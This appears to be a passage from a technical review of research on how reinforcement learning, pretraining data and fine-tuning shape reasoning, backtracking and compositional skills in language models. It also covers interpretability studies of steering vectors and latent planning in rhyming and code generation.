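Both sides of this dispute treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails every attempt. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that a finite number of attempts can't distinguish a zero probability of success from a very small one. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail 64 attempts in a row 53% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, 64 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 4.6%, and 1,024 failures with a rate as high as 0.29%.

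With more attempts, the starting model might therefore have answered Zhai and colleagues' five new questions. Likewise, a trained model might still solve the problems it seems to have lost if it had more attempts. Changing the temperature or prompt can also change which problems a model solves, since both affect how often it produces an unusual answer.

For this reason, Qu asks whether a model succeeds often enough for training to learn from its successes. A model may be able to produce both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000, but reinforcement learning can easily find only the first. If training makes eight attempts per visit to a problem, the rarer solution will appear about once in 12,500 visits.

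The same reasoning applies to behaviours such as backtracking. Reflection words appeared in only about 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, though reinforcement learning can still reward a behaviour that rare. But pass@k on natural problems doesn't show which skills the starting model lacked, because nobody knows everything its pretraining text contained.

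## Experiments that control what a model has learned before reinforcement learning

Some researchers generate the pretraining data themselves and train a small model from scratch, so that they know what it has learned before reinforcement learning. Others teach an existing model invented skills that are unlikely to appear in its earlier training data. With either method, they can leave out one kind of example, such as corrected mistakes, and see what later training achieves without it. Invented skills give weaker control because the existing model has already been trained on many texts that describe sequences of steps.

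### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether training on text that contains mistakes teaches a model to correct itself. They used a program to generate school mathematics problems, because web pages rarely show a mistake followed by its correction. Each problem describes how several quantities, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, depend on each other, and asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers stay small.

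The usual mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the values it depends on. Ye and colleagues deliberately inserted such mistakes into correct solutions. Before each step, with probability *p*, the program names a quantity that can't be calculated yet and adds a special token that means "go back". It can do this several times in a row, so each step has *p*/(1 − *p*) false starts on average, which is one when *p* is 0.5.

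The researchers pretrained models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% with *p* = 0.5. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the one whose data contained errors was trained on fewer problems.

The model made few mistakes even though its training data contained them. With *p* = 0.2, it backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the correct step was still the most likely continuation. *S2R* excluded failed solutions from the training loss, but the researchers didn't need to do this with the mistakes here.

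Detecting errors was much easier for the models than correcting them. With a little extra training, a model that had seen only correct solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready. But using this detector to reject bad steps and sample new ones raised solution accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. The detector's 99% accuracy was measured over all the quantities in a problem, and it caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Even a perfect detector with up to 50 retries raised solution accuracy only to 87%.

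A longer version of the study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tested whether a model can learn correction after pretraining. The researchers took the model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on data with *p* = 0.2. They mainly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows percent accuracy on problems with 23 operations.

| Training | Question after the facts | Question before the facts |
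|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| Error-free pretraining, then smallest LoRA update | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Error-free pretraining, then largest LoRA update | 78.8 | 74.1 |
| Error-free pretraining, then training of all weights | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Pretraining on mistakes and corrections | 91.6 | 88.3 |

Light fine-tuning failed even with about as many training steps as pretraining. Training all the weights worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining, so the researchers regard it as continued pretraining. The result therefore concerns how much of the model has to change as well as when the model sees the corrections.

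Ye and colleagues strongly discourage developers from using fine-tuning to teach correction. That advice goes beyond their evidence, because their models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning. A model pretrained on web text has probably been trained on some, which may be why 1,000 examples were enough to prepare Llama for reinforcement learning on Countdown.

Some of the benefit may also come from the model learning to be more careful about the order of its steps, rather than learning to correct errors. In another version of the data, the program used a random later step as the false start, even if that step was already possible and so wasn't a mistake. At *p* = 0.1, these fake mistakes raised accuracy to 90.1% and 88.3% in the two formats, compared with 90.6% and 81.7% for real mistakes at the same rate. Too many fake mistakes did harm, and at *p* = 0.5 accuracy fell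 to 61.1% and 54.7%.

### Reflection in peptide sequences

A model can learn what a correction looks like from English phrases such as "I was wrong". Protein models write sequences that consist only of amino acids, so they have no such phrases to learn from. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) added a "reflect" token to serve this purpose. Their model reads measurements from a mass spectrometer and writes the amino acids of a peptide, a short chain like those in proteins. The researchers inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by the "reflect" token and then the right amino acid.

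Models pretrained on these sequences used the token in 2.3% to 4.5% of test sequences. A model trained on the token only during fine-tuning never used it. This agrees with the result for light fine-tuning in mathematics, but here ordinary pretraining data can't have contained any reflection.

However, reflection explains little of the improvement in accuracy. In the best version, which had errors in 90% of its training sequences, the share of entirely correct peptides rose from 52.1% to 59.9%, averaged over nine species. This model used the token in 4.5% of sequences, and only 12.7% of its reflections corrected an error. If each of those sequences contained one reflection, the corrections would repair about 0.6% of all sequences. The model kept its original choice in 67.8% of reflections, and in the remaining 19.5% it presumably changed the amino acid without correcting an error. The researchers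 found that the inserted errors also reduced overfitting, since the same sequence looked different each time the model saw it. This effect probably accounts for much more of the gain.

### Which learned pattern reinforcement learning strengthens

Neither of these studies used reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) applied it to models of 150 million or one billion parameters that they had pretrained on known mixtures of data. Most of the mixtures combined mathematical web pages and code with up to three collections of model-written solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM contains short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contains programs in a different style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The reward depended only on whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem was right.

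A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections at first wrote solutions in all three formats. Within one pass through the training questions, reinforcement learning made it use TinyGSM's format almost exclusively. Accuracy rose most during this shift, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. With a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language. Pass@64 held steady, and pass@1 ended up about the same as with the smaller penalty.

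Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the format that was most common or most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's. In a repeat of the experiment with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares but came to use OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though its solutions in TinyGSM's format had been more accurate. Its overall accuracy fell. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections came to use mostly ordinary language, which had been its rarest format.

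The spread of "wait" during reinforcement learning could have a similar cause. If the pretraining data included some reasoning traces from another model, and solutions in that style were right more often, reinforcement learning could make the whole style more common, including its expressions of doubt. This remains only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues didn't measure backtracking. They also tracked formats they had put into the data, so their design was better suited to finding old patterns than new ones. Choosing a format can't be the only source of improvement, since a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved with reinforcement learning.

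### How far reinforcement learning can go beyond pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied when reinforcement learning does more than make a model reliable. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning using problems whose length varied between experiments. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out most of the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on natural problems.

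On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the length of the training problems. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The pretrained model could solve some problems of that length within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20 operations. The training problems therefore had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for the model to solve occasionally.

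Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain when models were allowed many attempts at each problem. They argue that standard mathematics and programming tests resemble problems in the models' pretraining data. The explanation is plausible but hard to check without the full training data.

Another experiment tested whether a model can apply its skills in a new setting. Two problems can involve the same calculations but describe different things, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting and only on two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to solve problems with up to 20 operations in the less familiar setting if those simple examples made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but failed to do so if they made up 0.1% or less.

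The researchers also compared reinforcement learning alone with a combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning that used the same total compute. The mid-training problems were similar in difficulty to those in the reinforcement learning stage. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, the combination did 10.8% better. Mid-training shows the model complete solutions to problems it rarely solves, which it would otherwise have to find by chance during reinforcement learning.

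### Combining skills that a model knows separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied the case in which a model has all the parts of a solution. They used functions that change a string of characters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its first letter, *f* turns "abc" into "cba", and *g* turns that into "ccba". They taught a model to apply each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine functions.

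The model learned to solve combinations of functions it hadn't seen, including longer ones than any in its reinforcement learning. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model a general method of combining functions.

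Other researchers got different results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning didn't help a model that could solve every part separately. It helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, and the model then improved on chains of three to five parts. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on single steps produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks. After reinforcement learning, it solved at most 1% of such tasks within 64 attempts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly by reinforcement learning stayed below 3% on problems with four string functions. A model that first practiced on worked combinations scored 40% to 48% before reinforcement learning and 50% to 61% after it.

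Easier problems may be able to replace worked combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model to rewrite strings one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The ordinary solution fitted this limit in 60% of the training problems, so the model could earn some rewards from the start.

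The researchers tested the pretrained model on 32 problems harder than any it had trained on, and it solved none of them in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check that the merged steps were valid. But these problems were hard mainly because of the token limit, and merging steps is a smaller invention than finding a solution with an unfamiliar structure.

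### Three starting points for reinforcement learning

Qu attributes much of this disagreement to differences between the starting models. She sorts models into three cases by how often they produce a complete solution and whether they can perform each component skill when told which one to use. These cases correspond closely to the three possible origins of the billing agent's change of mind.

| Case | Component skills | Complete solutions | What should help |
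|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Present | Frequent enough to reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Missing composition | Present | Absent or very rare | Examples of combinations, easier problems or partial solutions, then reinforcement learning |
| Missing component skill | At least one absent | Absent or very rare | Teaching the missing skill first |

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. For example, F turns 27418 into 74182, and G then turns 74182 into 04182. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models learned different parts of the task through supervised fine-tuning, then went through identical reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 in percent on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

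| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models then gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward.

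Gemma improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. A test on other problems can therefore miss the rare successes that training depends on. Gemma's score is an average of three runs, and its pass@64 was only slightly higher, at 50.0%. Each run must therefore have solved a given problem either nearly every time or almost never, and one run may have learned much more than another.

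The table also shows why it is hard to tell whether a model lacks a component skill. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations could almost never perform G when asked for it alone. But they sometimes used it correctly in a complete solution, and reinforcement learning made these solutions more common. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether measuring component skills improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. Component skills did make the examples far more effective. After the same 300 combinations, Qwen3-1.7B started at 75.1% if it had learned both operations and at 0.3% if it had learned only F.

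### Applying the three cases to backtracking

Backtracking also requires several skills. The model has to notice that the evidence contradicts its current explanation, give that explanation up, choose a point to return to, and propose something else. Two models that never backtrack could lack different skills and therefore need different training.

If a base model already reflects occasionally, reinforcement learning may only need to make it reflect more often. However, the reward favors reflection only if it leads to more correct answers.

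*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyses a case of this kind mathematically. The model searches a graph in which a fork leads to *W* branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch has *K* consecutive stretches, each with *L* parallel routes. Pretraining has taught the model every permitted move, including moves backwards, and it chooses among them at random.

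Supervised fine-tuning on the shortest routes doesn't teach this model to retreat, because those routes contain no dead ends. On its way back from a wrong branch, it keeps reaching points where one route leads on towards the fork and *L* routes lead back into the branch. Its expected search time grows in proportion to

*W* × *L*^*K*

Reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the target and penalises long searches teaches the model to keep retreating until it reaches the fork. The expected time then grows only in proportion to *W* × *K*. With three branches, three stretches and five routes, this product is 9, while the earlier expression equals 375. Supervised fine-tuning on searches by the model trained with reinforcement learning can also produce efficient backtracking. The proof covers a very simple model that chooses each move based only on its previous move, with no information about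 where the target is.

A model may instead have the component skills but not combine them. To detect this, Qu suggests giving a model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it finishes. To test backtracking, a researcher could supply a flawed solution and a statement that it is wrong. The tests of OLMo-2's pretraining checkpoints did this with "Wait, I made a mistake", which made correct answers much more common. A model that improves this way can repair some errors but doesn't start doing so by itself. Worked examples of backtracking could help it combine the component skills, as they may have for Llama on Countdown.

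If a model can't recognise an error even when asked about the step that contains it, rewarding final answers is unlikely to help. The model first needs practice at finding errors, and the mathematics experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that it may need further training to learn to repair them.

These diagnoses are harder to make for a real agent. Most of the models in the controlled experiments have fewer than two billion parameters, and their tasks consist of a few operations that a program can check. Software repair, by contrast, has no fixed list of component skills, and an agent can find the right repair in several ways. Most of the experiments also test how models combine operations rather than how they respond to their own mistakes. A larger model trained on far more varied text may already be able to combine skills that these small models had to learn to put together.

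## What the inside of models shows about planning and backtracking

Researchers can examine and change a large model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text, even though they can't control what it learned in pretraining. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, usually several thousand numbers long. Researchers have searched these activations for the beginnings of backtracking in base models and for plans that don't appear in a model's output.

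### How a steering vector tests for cause

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. To make one for backtracking, they average the activations around passages where the model backtracks, then subtract the average over all of the model's text. If each token had only two activations, and they averaged (4, 1) around backtracking and (1, 1) overall, the vector would be (3, 0). They then add the vector while the model writes and check whether the model backtracks more.

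Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tested a steering vector for backtracking in three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. GPT-4o marked the backtracking in the models' reasoning traces on 500 tasks. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

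Reading activations without changing them can't show whether they cause backtracking. If a model backtracks mostly late in a trace, a program could predict backtracking from activations that only reflect how much the model has written, but altering those activations wouldn't make the model backtrack. Steering does change the activations, by adding a vector to them, but any large disturbance might make a model backtrack. Researchers therefore need to compare the steering vector with other disturbances.

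### A direction that the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared base Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it by distillation. They ran both models on the same 300 traces, written by the reasoning model. For each model, they computed a backtracking vector from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the points where the reasoning model had backtracked. Those tokens usually fell around the start of the preceding sentence.

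Either vector made the reasoning model, but not the base model, write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect on how often the reasoning model wrote "wait" than random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning, though noise also increased it somewhat. The base model's vector seems to represent something more abstract than the words "wait" or "but", since it didn't work by directly raising their probability. Ward and colleagues couldn't identify what it represents.

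If the base model could already fully backtrack, its own vector should have triggered backtracking. The result instead suggests that fine-tuning gave an existing signal a new use. In the billing example, the base model might already have a signal that the test results don't fit the theory, and fine-tuning might train it to change course when that signal is present.

The negative result for the base model is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted only "wait" and "hmm". When Liu and colleagues looked for reflection in the same model, they often found the phrase "think again", which that count would miss. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it is active throughout ordinary reasoning and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it. The study covers one model, which learned by imitating traces, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does.

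### A reasoning model that steers its base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested both kinds of training by building hybrids. In a hybrid, the base model writes the text and a reasoning model decides when to steer it. The researchers built each one in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to sort the sentences of the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, based on the activations. Each category stands for a kind of reasoning, such as numerical calculation.
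2. They had the base model read the reasoning model's traces and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.
3. On new problems, both models read the text so far. Where they disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. Another small network sets the strength.

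The table shows some of the results on MATH-500, in percent. The "ORZ" models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
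| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers report 11% for distilled models, but their results give that average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. The 76% average depends heavily on small models and easy problems. With the 7- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ models, the hybrids closed only about half the gap on the two harder tests.

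Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The best evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter models, because they share a base model and have nearly the same gap to close. The Llama result also agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that steering didn't make the Llama base model backtrack.

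One objection is that the vectors may carry the reasoning model's knowledge, since the researchers trained them to reproduce its tokens. The reasoning model also reads along and chooses each intervention. The researchers reply that the hybrids with ORZ models steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens, which they consider too few to pass on answers. This isn't conclusive, because a choice among 15 vectors can convey up to 3.9 bits. At that rate, 60 interventions in a 500-token solution could convey over 200 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits.

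The distilled models provide better evidence that the method does not simply pass on answers. Their hybrids used the same method, had equally accurate reasoning models to guide them and steered more tokens. Passing on answers should therefore have helped them too, but they gained little. However, ORZ traces may be closer to the base model's own style, which would make them easier to reproduce by steering. The researchers acknowledge that better-trained vectors might close more of the gap for distilled models.

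They also tested the method with parts of it randomized, using the smaller ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. With random vectors, the hybrids did worse than the base models alone. With the trained vectors but a randomly chosen category, the hybrids closed 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. Choosing the right category therefore matters, but some of the gain doesn't depend on it.

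All four ORZ models started from Qwen2.5, so some of the reasoning in their base models may come from text written by other models. The hybrids' scores measure correct answers, so they don't show that steering made a base model backtrack.

### Small vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Another method avoids the objection about leaked knowledge because it doesn't use a reasoning model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector, which started at zero. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right. Their earlier work found that training a vector in every layer could match full fine-tuning. This time they trained a vector in only one layer at a time, and many of these vectors produced a substantial share of the gain.

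In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the untrained and fully trained models. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of what the vector added. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and helped much less.

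Reinforcement learning can therefore raise scores considerably without teaching a model to reason in a new way or to backtrack. A good opening may prompt the model to use a style of solution it could already produce. This could also explain part of the hybrids' gains, since they too started from Qwen2.5 models.

The opening word doesn't fully explain the improvement. A vector in the second-to-last layer helped more, and it also made the model favour words that continue the work, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". Vectors in earlier layers changed the model's final activations in a different direction than the last-layer vector did.

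Sinii and colleagues also moved sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less accurate. Some useful directions evidently survive fine-tuning, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment, but others don't.

A vector of a few thousand numbers can hold little new knowledge, so these results support the view that reinforcement learning makes better use of what a model already has. The results come from fairly small models tested on mathematics. Longer training on varied tasks might add abilities that no single vector could reproduce.

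### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

An agent usually writes its plan down, but a model may also prepare for later text without saying so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

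The researchers used a second network to translate activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model described the hunger as "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since the line no longer compared the hunger to an animal.

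In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they added the "green" feature. In the carrot couplet, adding the "green" feature changed the ending only when they added it at the line break.

These experiments show that the model can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tools miss some plans. They report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present.

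### Why predicting a future word isn't enough

Some earlier studies trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this evidence is too weak. If a model always writes the even numbers in order, a probe can predict many of its future numbers, but the model needs no plan to write them.

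They use the term latent planning only when a model's representation of a future word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

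Their simplest test does require both. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the largest did so more than 80% of the time. Switching off features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", making those features five times as strong made "an" more likely.

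In a similar test about how many dogs remained, smaller models could find the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so their failures weren't only due to being unable to work out the later word.

Couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen3 models did much less of it here. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. This redirected the larger models to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about as often from either line, so the earlier words in the altered line had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

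The models generally began the second line with little preparation, then looked back for the rhyme near its end. The larger ones sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

### The dispute over where a plan begins

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They steered 23 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families at the end of the first line, which changed the rhyme. They also showed each model its own second line with the last word removed and without the first line. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured it.

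These words might make the rhyme more likely without any planning. A first line ending in "wing" tends to produce a second line about birds, which may end in "sing" because of its subject. The steering vectors could have a similar effect, since a vector computed from lines ending in "light" and "night" may encode those subjects as well as the sound.

The two studies also set different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether the line favoured its rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an altered line favoured a new rhyme more than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering during the test, which might have hidden a small difference.

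Another problem is that steering at the last word of the first line, where Maar and colleagues' method worked in every model, is much like replacing that word. If the researchers change the activations of "wing", any model that uses the first line when choosing a rhyme would choose a different one, whether or not it had planned ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore compares the last word with the line break that follows it. The paper distinguishes a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can predict the rhyme unusually well, from a "causally active planning site", where changing the activations changes the rhyme. To find causally active sites, Ma and Rui ran the model on two first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. The table shows the percentage of cases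 in which copying the activations in all layers produced the rhyme from the second run.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme from the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at that position. Around its thirtieth layer, five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copied the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break. The other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break.

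This is strong evidence that a successful probe can detect information the model doesn't use at that position. It doesn't show that the other models never plan, because a model that keeps drawing on the last word could choose its words to suit the rhyme without storing a copy at the line break. The copying test also measures only the final rhyme, so it would not establish backward planning even in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines.

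*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's early activations share with its later ones, instead of using probes. The amount depended on how much foresight the task required. The activations also held information about correct answers that the model didn't write. This information might help a model backtrack, but the study didn't change the activations to test whether the model used it.

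### From a future word to an agent's task

Writing code is closer to an agent's work than writing poetry. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined how Gemma-2-2B wrote short programs. One program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. When the model began writing the sort command, a feature for the "1" that would later select the second item was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the command early and the program failed its test.

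The researchers tested 60 programs that the instruction-tuned model had written correctly. The model had planned ahead in 13 and chosen words only as they came up in 11. The rest were unclear. The base model solved all 11 tasks that the tuned model had done without planning, but only seven of the 13 in which it had planned. The base model often planned in those 13 too, though sometimes towards a wrong formula. This suggests that instruction tuning improved the choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan. But the researchers had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only match it or do worse. On the carrot couplet, the tuned model showed no sign of planning.

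Planning a rhyme is still much simpler than planning an agent's task. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. Nothing outside the model changed in the meantime, and it had to prepare for only one word, whereas planning benchmarks require whole sequences of actions. An agent can also write its plan into the prompt and reread it hundreds of steps later.

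These experiments also don't reveal a general planner that could take on larger tasks. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn separate mechanisms for common tasks, as far as their size allows.

They also suggest why pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, so planning ahead may help it more. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where an early choice limits what it can do much later.
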